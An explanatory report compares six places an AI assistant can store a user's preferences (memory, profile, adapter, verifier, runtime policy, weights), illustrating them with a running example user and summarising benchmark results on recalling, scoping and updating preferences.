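# Choosing where an AI system should store a user's preferences: memory, profile, adapter, verifier, runtime policy or weights

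## Six places where a user's preference can be stored

Personalisation means fitting an AI system to one particular person. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its effect: the same task leads to different outcomes for different users, because the system gathers their preferences and acts on them. The system has to keep each preference somewhere until it is needed, and developers can choose among six parts of the system, which this report calls stores. Memory and profiles hold text that software adds to the model's input, adapters and weights are numbers inside the model, and verifiers and runtime policies act on what the model produces. The choice matters because the stores may differ in how easy it is to add, find or remove a preference.

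### From a prompt to an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. If x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the answer, the model computes P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1) at step t, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these terms.

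The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Developers set the weights by training. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower material. In one common form of fine-tuning, people judge answers and the training makes the answers they prefer more probable. For that step, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and produces a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Using the finished model is called inference. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, even if a user corrects the model many times in one conversation.

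The corrections have an effect during the conversation because they are in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. The window also holds the developer's instructions, the rest of the conversation and anything else the software adds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text is temporary, so each new session begins with "partial amnesia" unless something saves the text elsewhere. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens to well over 100,000, but models still use information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near its beginning or end, so pasting in everything a user ever wrote is a poor solution even when it fits. The usual remedy is retrieval. Software keeps records outside the model and converts each record and the incoming request into lists of numbers, which are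 close together when the meanings are similar. It then pastes only the nearest records into the prompt.

A language model by itself cannot send an email or pay for groceries. It can write a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments (the shop, the items, the price). Ordinary software then carries out the call, so software can always block a purchase before the payment is made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "system" for the model together with this surrounding software, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

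### One user with eight preferences

Suppose that a user, Marta, lets an assistant answer her questions, draft her email, order her food and run her calendar. She has eight preferences:

1. She wants short answers.
2. She has a peanut allergy.
3. She wants vegetarian meals, but only this week.
4. She writes email in a style that 600 past emails show and that she has never described.
5. She uses one fixed format for citations.
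6. She used to want meetings in the morning and recently changed to afternoons.
7. She wants to confirm any purchase over 100 euros before the assistant makes it.
8. She wants the assistant to store no health details beyond the allergy.

A realistic list would be longer. The 60 user profiles in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) contain an average of 43 preferences each, and those cover little more than the style of answers, such as how to lay out algebra or format code. Marta's eight are enough to show how much preferences can differ. In their survey, Xu and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the system has to infer from behaviour. Marta's email style is implicit, and she can state the other seven. They also separate behavioural preferences (how to communicate) from topical ones (what the user wants in a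 given context). The last two items on Marta's list fit neither category well, because they limit what the assistant may do, whatever the topic.

### The six stores on one path

**External memory** (M_u, where u stands for the user) is a database of separate records about a user. When a request arrives, software retrieves some of these records into the prompt. In *HabitusMem* (2026) a record has four fields, and Marta's third preference would read: vegetarian meals | evidence: user statement | scope: this week | status: active. The record for a preference the user has asked the system to forget carries the status "retracted" and an instruction not to mention the matter, so the topic itself stays on file, which would be awkward for somebody with Marta's eighth preference.

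**A user profile** (P_u) is a short text or set of fields that summarises a user and goes into the prompt. The system in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) starts with a form of empty categories, which a language model fills in and revises as the user interacts with the system. A profile differs from a memory because it merges evidence. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The three events become one statement, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which is shorter and more useful than the events but omits their dates and number. Commercial products can contain both stores. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories, which are individual items, and a memory summary, which is a profile; users can also add custom instructions.

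**A personal adapter** (Δ_u) is a small set of parameters (trained numbers, such as a model's weights) that belongs to one user and that software adds to an unchanged base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the network multiplies its input v by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so the layer computes Wv + BAv. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

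Adapters take up little storage because B and A are thin. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have 98,304 if they are four numbers wide. For all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. GPT-3 is an old model, and these adapters taught it tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, rather than a user's preferences, but the storage arithmetic is the same. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) puts personal adapters at under 1% of a model's parameters and describes a full copy per user as prohibitively expensive.

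**A verifier** (V_u) is a model or program that scores or checks an answer against a user's preferences. It can be a reward model trained on one user's choices, a general language model given written criteria, or a few lines of code that check citation format. The most common use is best-of-N selection, in which the system generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

**A runtime policy** (G_u) is a rule or setting, such as a spending limit, that software around the model enforces while the model runs. The software permits a tool call, blocks it or waits until the user confirms it.

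**The shared weights** (θ) are the parameters of the base model, which serve every user. They already contain the preferences of the many people whose judgements went into fine-tuning. If a developer writes Marta's preference for short answers into θ, everybody gets short answers.

The literature usually treats these as rival methods with a formula each. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetPilot*, write down conditioning through the prompt, a user-specific change to the parameters, and best-of-N selection as three separate interfaces. They fit on one path, with a check on actions at the end:

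```
(1)  y_1, …, y_N  ~  p( · | x, P_u, R(x, M_u) ; θ + Δ_u )
(2)  y  =  the draft y_j with the highest score V_u(x, y_j)
(3)  an action a proposed in y runs only if G_u(a) = permit
```

In line 1 the system draws N drafts from the model with weights θ plus adapter Δ_u, given the request x, the profile and the records R(x, M_u) retrieved from memory. In line 2 it picks a draft, and in line 3 it allows or blocks that draft's actions. A chatbot without personalisation is the special case with no profile, records or adapter, only one draft, and no user-specific rules in G_u.

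Say Marta writes, "Order dinner for Friday, three people." Retrieval finds the record about vegetarian meals, and the profile includes the allergy. The model writes four drafts, each with a proposed order, and the verifier gives a low score to the one with satay sauce. The selected draft contains a tool call for 130 euros, so the runtime policy holds it until Marta confirms. This is one of several ways to divide preferences among the stores, and allocating all eight properly takes evidence about how each store performs.

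After answering a request, the system may update M_u. Marta's eighth preference concerns this update rather than any answer. It still fits the path if we count a write to memory as an action, which G_u can then check as it checks a purchase.

Activation steering fits less neatly into these six places. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the intermediate values that the network computes. *FleetPilot* prepares vectors from each user's past interactions and retrieves them according to the request. The stored vectors work much like an external memory, except that people can't read them.

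### Personal, readable, binding

Discussions of personalisation often conflate three properties of a preference store: whether it belongs to one user, whether people can read it, and whether the system must follow the preferences in it.

The technique does not determine whether a store is shared or belongs to one user. Zhou and colleagues observe that a single set of weights serves millions of people and has no parameter-level mechanism for telling them apart, so θ is shared. But an adapter may be shared too. *HabitusMem* uses one LoRA adapter, with 205 million parameters, to write memory records across both of its benchmarks. A verifier can be a common judge that reads each user's profile. It can also be partly shared: *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that split the score into a universal part and an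 individual part. Runtime policies come in layers, and a company's spending rule may override Marta's.

People can read memory records, profiles and runtime policies because they are text or settings. Adapters and shared weights are numbers, so nobody could learn how Marta signs her emails by reading the 35 megabytes in an adapter. People can read a verifier's criteria if somebody wrote them, but not if they were learned through training. Even the information a user can read may be incomplete. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some of what the system may use, and that the list of sources below an answer may not show every factor behind it.

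The third property causes the most trouble. A store is advisory if the model may fail to follow it, and everything in a prompt is advisory. One of the prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the 20 memories most similar to the request and lets the model judge which of them help. Stricter wording would make compliance more likely but would not guarantee it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's own figures for how often ChatGPT adheres to a user's preferences, which were 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. If these are shares of test cases, more than a quarter of the answers in 2026 still did not follow the preference.

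A preference stored in parameters is not binding either. Zhou and colleagues describe fine-tuning for alignment as probabilistic shaping, in contrast to external constraints, which enforce deterministically. A verifier comes closer to enforcement, but it only chooses among the drafts it receives. If all four dinners contain peanuts, the system returns the best-scoring one unless it is allowed to return none.

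The last option, a runtime policy, can enforce only a narrow range of preferences. It can stop a payment of 130 euros because the price is a field in the tool call, but it cannot make an email sound like Marta. It also enforces rules exactly as written, so a limit on single purchases would allow two orders of 60 euros even if their total exceeds it.

A rule can be personal and readable without being enforced. *AdaMem* (2026) writes the user's wishes about what the system may remember into a short text called the Memory Policy, which is applied before anything is stored. Because a model applies the policy, *AdaMem* tests both for learning the wrong policy and for failing to follow a correct one. Marta's ban on health details would be advisory in that design. Software that rejects every record with a health label would enforce the ban, provided the labels are correct.

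The table compares the six stores. Its last column gives only the direct operation, and traces of a preference can remain elsewhere. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

| Store | What it holds | When it acts | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External memory (M_u) | Separate records about the user | Before the model writes, if retrieval selects the record | The user and the operator, where the product displays it | Correct or delete the record |
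| User profile (P_u) | A short summary in text or fields | Before the model writes, whenever the profile is in the prompt | The user and the operator, where the product displays it | Edit the line, and correct the evidence behind it |
| Personal adapter (Δ_u) | Parameters trained on the user's data | At every token, for this user | Nobody directly; its content shows only in behaviour | Remove the whole adapter, or retrain it without the data |
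| Verifier (V_u) | Written criteria, code or a trained scorer | After the drafts, before the user sees an answer | Anyone with access, if it is text or code; nobody directly, if trained | Edit the criteria, or retrain or remove the scorer |
| Runtime policy (G_u) | Rules and settings | When the model proposes an action or a memory write | The user and the operator, where the product displays it | Change the setting; completed actions stay completed |
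| Shared weights (θ) | Behaviour learned from many people's data | At every token, for every user | Nobody directly | Retrain, or go back to an earlier version, for everyone |

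## Sorting a preference before storing it

Before choosing a store, a system has to make the write decision, which is whether to keep a piece of evidence about a user, for how long, and for which situations. Suppose Marta writes on Monday, "No meat, please, I'm eating vegetarian this week." If the system saves "Marta is vegetarian", the statement will be just as wrong in a profile or an adapter as in a memory. If the system saves nothing, she will have to repeat herself on Tuesday.

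### Seven questions about a piece of evidence

Seven questions help decide whether to store a preference, and the answers also favour some stores over others. These links between answers and stores are tendencies rather than strict rules, because they are based on how the stores work (for example, people can edit text, and software can block an action).

| Question | One answer, and what it favours | The opposite answer, and what it favours |
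|---|---|---|
| Did the user state it, or did the system infer it? | Stated: a memory record, a profile line or a rule | Inferred: a memory record marked as a guess, until the user confirms it or many examples support it |
| How long will it hold? | For days or one project: the current session, or a memory record with an end date | For years: a profile, or an adapter if it is hard to describe |
| For which tasks, tools and people does it hold? | For one of them: a memory record that states its scope | For everything this user does: a profile. For all users: the shared weights |
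| Can software check compliance? | Yes: a verifier for answers, a runtime policy for actions | No: a profile, an adapter or a trained verifier |
| What does a violation cost? | Money or health: a runtime policy if software can check it, otherwise a question to the user | Slight annoyance: any advisory store |
| How sensitive is it? | Very: no store, or text that the user can inspect and delete | Hardly: any store |
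| How many examples support it? | One or two: a memory record | Hundreds: an adapter or a trained verifier |

*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two lifespans for stored information. A fact about the user, such as a stable taste, should stay until the user changes it, while a decision within a project should stay at least until the project ends. Marta's vegetarian week has a known end, so its record can include the end date.

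How sensitive a fact is depends on the person as well as the topic. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) gave their synthetic users privacy labels taken from individual answers to a real survey, and the same category of fact can be private for one user and harmless for another. A fixed list of sensitive topics would therefore misjudge some people. In and colleagues recommend that a system get explicit consent before storing personal information, especially if it is sensitive or the system will keep it for a long time.

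The answers can also conflict. A mistake about Marta's peanut allergy could put her in hospital, which is a reason to check the allergy wherever food comes up, but health information should be kept in as few copies as possible. A single text record that several checks read would satisfy both requirements. For her email style, most of the answers favour trained parameters, because she has never described the style, no simple program can check it, and there are 600 examples of it. The exception is sensitivity, since those emails presumably contain other people's private information too.

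### Save, use once, check or ask

Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, turn the decision into a choice among four actions:

- Persist if the user deliberately states a standing preference ("I always prefer dark mode"), if somebody with the authority to do so sets a constraint, or if the fact is stable.
- Keep the instruction for the session if it covers only one document, conversation or period ("Use APA for this report").
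- Verify with an outside source if a fact about the world may have changed, such as a restaurant's opening hours.
- Clarify with the user if the meaning, scope or duration is unclear and matters ("Make it like last time", when several documents fit), if preferences conflict with no clear order between them, or if somebody else reported the preference.

When it is unclear whether a preference should be stored permanently, the rules choose the weaker commitment. Li and colleagues argue that a wrong lasting record can distort many later answers, whereas the user sees an unnecessary question at once. They assume that the wrong record is more harmful but don't measure it. The assumption seems right for Marta's allergy, but she would soon stop using an assistant that asked about every punctuation choice.

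Four models were tested on 70 scenarios, each with an earlier exchange, a candidate record and a later request. Adding five short rules to the definitions of the actions raised the share of correct choices from 81.4% to 84.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 62.9% to 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two small open models also improved, Gemma4-E4B from 62.9% to 72.9% and Qwen3.5-9B from 55.7% to 62.9%. Only Haiku's gain was statistically significant. The scenarios are also rather predictable, since always picking the most common correct action for each scenario type would score 80%.

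Even with the rules, the models were much better at recognising when to check an outside source than when to ask the user. Every model recognised at least 16 of the 18 scenarios that called for an outside source. Of the 12 that called for asking the user, Haiku recognised nine, Sonnet eight, Gemma three and Qwen one. Part of the gap may come from the rules, because the short version left out conflicts, second-hand preferences and some expired ones. Li and colleagues have written a complete version but have not run any model on it.

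Accuracy was even lower when the models had to call a tool, which is closer to how an agent works, instead of naming an action. When neither condition included the rules, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 52.9% and Gemma's from 62.9% to 15.7%. Gemma wrote to memory 41 times, 34 of them wrongly, and never asked the user anything. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the tools may not be the only cause. I would still be wary of any system whose developers have tested its write decisions only by asking the model to name an action.

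### Asking first and learning from corrections

A developer can make the question a fixed step in the procedure instead of leaving it to the model. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) does this with a loop called PAHF, which starts with an empty memory for each user.

1. Before acting, the agent searches the user's memory. If the request is ambiguous and memory contains nothing relevant, the agent asks one question and saves the answer.
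2. The agent acts on the request, the retrieved notes and any answer it has just received.
3. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it. A language model judges whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping, which removes remarks such as "thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model rewrites that note; otherwise the system adds a new one.

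The questions and the corrections fix different errors. If Marta has never mentioned meeting times, the agent can detect that the preference is missing and ask her. If its memory contains "prefers mornings" but she has since switched to afternoons, there is no missing preference to detect, so only a correction can fix the error.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a user makes T requests, changes preferences K times, and leaves a fraction γ of the requests ambiguous. The agent may ask k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the probability of a wrong action by at least m. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

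```
K + γT / m^k
```

because each change costs one mistake before the correction arrives. With 1,000 requests, three changes, 20% ambiguity and one question that divides the error by four, the limit is 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes. An agent that never learns from corrections does far worse. In the proof's simplest case, with two possible actions and one change at a random moment, it makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average, or 250. The proof assumes truthful answers and corrections that reveal the right action, and real users will not always provide either.

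The experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, and simulated users. Forty users asked the agent to fetch or put away objects at home or in an office. Another 20 used it to shop online, where it chose one of three products or none. The agent learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and tested it again. The table shows the share of test tasks completed correctly.

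| What the agent had | Objects, original preferences | Objects, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory and questions | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

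In the object tasks, an agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so it stopped asking and kept acting on them. Corrections account for most of the final success, and adding questions to them gained 0.5 to 3.4 points. The questions helped mainly earlier, when they prevented some wrong actions with new users.

### What deserves saving differs between users

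PAHF applies the same test of what is worth saving to every user, but In and colleagues argue that no single test can suit everyone. They give the example of Alice, who develops recipes over many months and occasionally asks about travel, and Bob, who is planning a honeymoon and only occasionally wants a recipe. The same conversation about pasta should be stored long-term for Alice but not for Bob.

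They simulated 20 such users and limited each memory to 200 records, deleting old ones when space ran out. After each conversation, a gate predicted whether the conversation belonged to a long project and stored it only if the prediction was yes. A perfect gate, which knew the user's habits, preserved more of the important facts and led to more correct answers. Its advantage in retention was largest when space was tightest.

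Actual gates achieved little of this. The best one kept a running list of each user's projects. With Qwen3-14B, it missed 11.5% of the conversations worth saving and let through 28% of the others; with GPT-5 mini, it missed only 1.8% but let through 65.2%. It did only marginally better than saving from every conversation, and two simpler gates did worse than no gate. The project list also failed after a user finished a project, because the model kept assigning one-off conversations to that project.

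The user could instead tell the system what to remember, which is the purpose of the written Memory Policy in *AdaMem*. Its benchmark follows an assistant through five ten-week stories. Each story has six people, and the user wants different things remembered about each, such as a manager's final decisions or a colleague's technical conclusions. Compared with Mem0, which extracts facts by one standard throughout, the policies raised the accuracy of later answers from 80.0% to 84.35% and cut stored records by 9.27%. These figures are averages over two models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash) and two kinds of feedback.

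The gains varied a good deal around the average. With DeepSeek and feedback that stated the user's wishes, the gain was 9.0 points on the five stories but only about 1.5 points on a larger set of 20. The confidence interval for the smaller gain included zero when based on scores from one of the two models that judged the answers.

In *AdaMem*, agreement between the learned policies and the user's wishes rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth when the user's corrections stated what to remember. When the model had to infer the wishes from corrected answers, agreement reached only 63.3%, and more of the substantive policy changes moved away from the wishes (46.1%) than towards them (37.1%). This is good evidence for treating stated and inferred preferences differently.

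Following the policy was harder than learning it. When the user's wishes were stated, the system saved 93.6% of the facts the user wanted but left out only 20.1% of the planned distractions. Mem0 left out 10.9%. Instructions to remember something therefore worked much better than instructions to leave something out. Marta's ban on storing health details is an instruction to leave something out.

### A preference applied too widely

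An accurate record can still cause errors if the system applies it in the wrong situation. Liang and colleagues give the example of Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke but who wants tea when she is sleepy. An agent that saves only "Kate likes Coke" will bring her Coke even when she wants tea. There are more opportunities for this mistake when an agent uses several tools or serves several users.

Wang and colleagues sort records into four scopes. A pair record applies to one user working with one agent, a user record to one user with every agent, an agent record to one agent with every user, and a global record to all users and agents. Marta's citation format could be a user record. If she wanted shorter replies from one agent and more detailed replies from another, she would need a pair record for each. A quirk in how one agent calls its tools belongs in an agent record, and a defect in a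 public software library can go in a global record.

Their system, MIXUA, limits each record e by two conditions:

```
Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)
```

Aud(e) is the set of user-agent pairs that may read the record, G(e) is the set for which it is valid, and D(e) is the set it can reach without exposing private information. Marta's allergy record is valid for every agent that orders her food, but that doesn't give her employer's travel agent permission to read it.

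Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing a scope, using three agents and four synthetic users. In one test, a user asked an agent not to share a work project's codename, server and ticket prefix with the user's other agents. Without pair records, some of these details appeared in the memory supplied to the other agents in 95% of personal tasks. With pair records, some still appeared in 22%. Another test used a software build setting that suited one agent but was wrong for the others. When memory had room for only about one record per scope, removing agent records cut the pass rate from 89% to 40%. The researchers designed both tests to provoke scope errors, and removing either scope made little difference on their ordinary tasks.

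A developer who measures only completed tasks can also miss the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave agents the wrong user's scoped records, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the right records. But they met only 21% to 33% of their own user's document preferences, down from 76% to 95%.

Starting with a narrow scope limits the damage from a mistake, and the system can widen the scope when more evidence arrives. One synthetic user in the study wanted the same document sections everywhere but a date format that varied by tool. MIXUA kept the sections in a user record and the exceptions in pair records, and the date was right in 26 of 27 documents written with the coding agent Codex. For another user, it found the same workspace convention in two pair records and promoted it to user scope.

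## Keeping preferences in external memory

A record that starts with a narrow scope needs a store where the system can easily widen, correct or replace it, and external memory is the obvious candidate. The difficulty is in using the record later, when the software has to find the right one for each request and the model then has to act on it.

### The life of a record

Suppose Marta writes, "Can you set up a call with Jonas? Mornings work best for me." The system first has to extract a preference from this message. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* describes VARS, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads the last few messages and writes each preference as a condition and an action. On test conversations, the model found 97.5% of the preferences that GPT-5.1 had labelled, but only 37.7% of the preferences it extracted matched those labels. VARS relies on later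 steps to filter out the extra preferences, but Marta would still have to read past them if she opened the memory to check it.

The record then goes into a database with details of its origin. VARS stores the original message, the session and turn it came from, and an embedding, which is the list of numbers used for similarity search. Zep, a memory system that links facts in a graph, keeps two dates, one for when something happened and one for when the system took it in. With fields from both systems, Marta's record might eventually look like this:

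```
condition:   scheduling work calls and meetings
action:      propose a time in the morning
source:      "Mornings work best for me", session 14, message 1
recorded:    12 January
valid until: 3 March
status:      replaced by record 218
```

The system adds the last two lines when it learns that Marta now wants afternoons. PAHF instead rewrites an old note if a correction resembles it, which keeps the memory short but loses the earlier version. A system that only adds records keeps both versions, and the model must work out from the dates which one is current. Marking the old record as replaced avoids both problems if the system notices that the two records conflict.

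When Marta later asks for a meeting with her accountant, the software computes an embedding E(q) of her request q and compares it with the embedding E(m) of each record m. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
similarity(q, m) = E(q) · E(m) / ( |E(q)| |E(m)| )
```

A second model, called a reranker, may then read each of the best candidates together with the request and score the candidates again. VARS doesn't search for preferences that apply to every request, such as the language of the answer, but puts up to ten of them directly into the prompt.

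Finally, the software pastes the selected records into the prompt, often as a numbered list above the request. The format can affect how well the model follows them. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind VARS, often failed to follow preferences written as conditions and actions but followed prose summaries more readily.

### What memory offers and what it costs

One statement is enough to create a record that can affect the next request, whereas an adapter needs a training run. Marta can also read the record, see which message it came from, and correct or delete it without changing her other preferences.

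External memory adds work to every request. *TRANSMEM* (2026) measured this work with Qwen3-8B. Its own memory system took 0.98 seconds from request to answer and processed about 1,820 tokens. A-MEM, which organises memory as linked notes, took 2.35 seconds and processed 3,400 tokens, partly because it calls a language model during retrieval. Both used far fewer tokens than pasting in the whole history, which averaged about 26,600 tokens per user. These measurements exclude the work of building the memory, which requires a language model to process the conversations beforehand.

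Memory also depends on the model's attention, since the model may ignore a record as it may ignore anything else in its prompt.

### Recalling a preference and acting on it

An assistant that correctly answers "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" may still recommend a picnic in a meadow in May. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured how often this happens. They took 50 synthetic personas with 20 preferences each, 1,000 in total, and placed every preference in a conversation in three versions:

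- In the explicit version, the user states it: "every spring I get hay fever from pollen."
- In the incidental version, it is a side detail of another task. The user wants help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- In the inferential version, the conversation is about the topic but never names the preference. The user describes watery eyes on windy days with blossom and asks for tablets that don't cause drowsiness.

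Each history also contained about 60 other conversations. After processing the whole history, a system took two tests per preference in separate sessions. The Know test was a direct question about the preference. The Act test was a request to which the preference was relevant, such as planning a spring picnic, but which did not mention it. GPT-5 judged the answers. To pass the Act test, an answer had to reflect the preference in a way that the same model's answer without memory did not.

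From the two tests, Feng and colleagues calculate the utilisation rate, the share of correctly recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

```
utilisation rate = N(recalled and acted on) / N(recalled)
```

A system that recalls 80 of 100 preferences and acts on 40 of those 80 has a rate of 50%.

The study covered four models that received the whole history in the prompt and 12 memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows seven of these 16 systems, with utilisation averaged over the three versions.

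| System | Recalled, explicit | Recalled, incidental | Recalled, inferential | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 52.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
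| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two-thirds |

Mem0 more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate. The histories averaged about 30,000 tokens and fitted easily into the model's 128,000-token window, so a lack of space cannot explain the poor result without Mem0. Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0 helps by reducing conversations to short facts, which the model can act on more easily. But the results for keyword search and Zep show that adding memory did not always help. Claude did best with no memory system. The study did not test Claude with Mem0, so a strong model might gain much less from it.

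Every system except keyword search had more trouble recalling preferences in the incidental version, where they come up in passing while the conversation is about something else, than in the inferential one. Recall of incidental health preferences was lower still, at 25.3% for the best system, Gemini. If Marta had mentioned her allergy only in an email she asked an assistant to polish, the assistant would probably have missed it.

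Health preferences had the lowest average utilisation among the systems built on GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 reached 44.8% for health preferences and 58.4% for neutral ones, such as enjoying quiet mornings with tea. The paper's detailed results contradict its claim that health was the weakest category for all systems. Claude acted on 71.3% of the health preferences it recalled and only 57.1% of the neutral ones, and Gemini also did better on health. The weakness on health may therefore be specific to GPT-4o-mini, the older, smaller model. Even so, Claude failed to act on one in eight of the health preferences that users had stated outright and that it could recall, a failure rate too high for preferences that affect safety, such as avoiding peanuts because of an allergy.

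To find the cause of such failures, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test and failed the Act test. They first gave GPT-4o-mini the original conversation containing the preference. If the model succeeded, they blamed retrieval. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain sentence. If it then succeeded, they concluded that it had not understood the conversation, and if it failed again, that it could not apply even a plainly stated preference.

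| Cause of failure | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All 722 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

More than four in five failures disappeared once the model had either the right conversation or a plain sentence stating the preference. This is a reason to write preferences down as plain statements when the system first learns of them. It also suggests why retrieval failed so often for explicit preferences. A request for a picnic plan does not resemble a record about hay fever the way the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" does.

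The Act test fails a suitable answer given with memory if the answer without memory happens to be equally suitable. Some answers also pass by luck. GPT-4o-mini recalled only 9.1% of the incidental preferences but passed 14.4% of the Act tests for them. The differences between systems are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### When a life event changes a preference

Feng and colleagues removed conversations in which a tested preference changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes directly, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. When a life event changed a user's preference, the user mentioned the event but did not state the new preference at that point, although later conversations sometimes expressed it. For instance, one user liked Socratic discussion until she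 became a chief executive, and then preferred direct frameworks.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions, each with five replies, and the model must choose the one that fits the user now. When a user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

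The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. The models therefore found the task difficult in general and also had a small bias towards old preferences.

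Retrieval made the results worse when Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages for the 2,484 questions about changed preferences. They chose the messages by keyword search, embeddings or recency.

| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 52.1% | 33.3% | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Ten messages from keyword search | 42.2% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
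| Ten most recent messages | 42.8% | 26.4% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Ten messages from embeddings of 384 numbers | 40.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Ten messages from embeddings of 1,536 numbers | 40.6% | 25.6% | 18.0% | 17.5% |

Mem0 scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, about the same as GPT-4.1 given the full history. Both scores are close to what guessing would give, so they are weak evidence of whether Mem0 can track changes.

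Keyword search found the conversation that caused the change on only 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it on 22.1%. This can happen with Marta's calendar if she never announces her switch to afternoons and only writes, "My son started nursery, and I take him there at nine." Weeks later she asks, "Find a time for the budget meeting." The old record about morning meetings shares a word and a topic with her request, while the nursery message shares neither. Keyword search ranks texts by shared words and embedding search ranks them by similarity of meaning, so both favour the outdated record over the nursery message. All ten results can then be about meetings, leaving out the nursery message.

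Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't help either. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues supplied just the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later expressions of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models were much better at using a stated change than at inferring one. When the models first took notes on the same conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference, and then answered from those notes, they scored only 21.5% and 42.0%.

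People can often infer a user's new preference from what the user says about an event. Three annotators saw the old preference next to the user's messages about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. Their task was easier because they knew which preference to consider and did not have to judge full replies.

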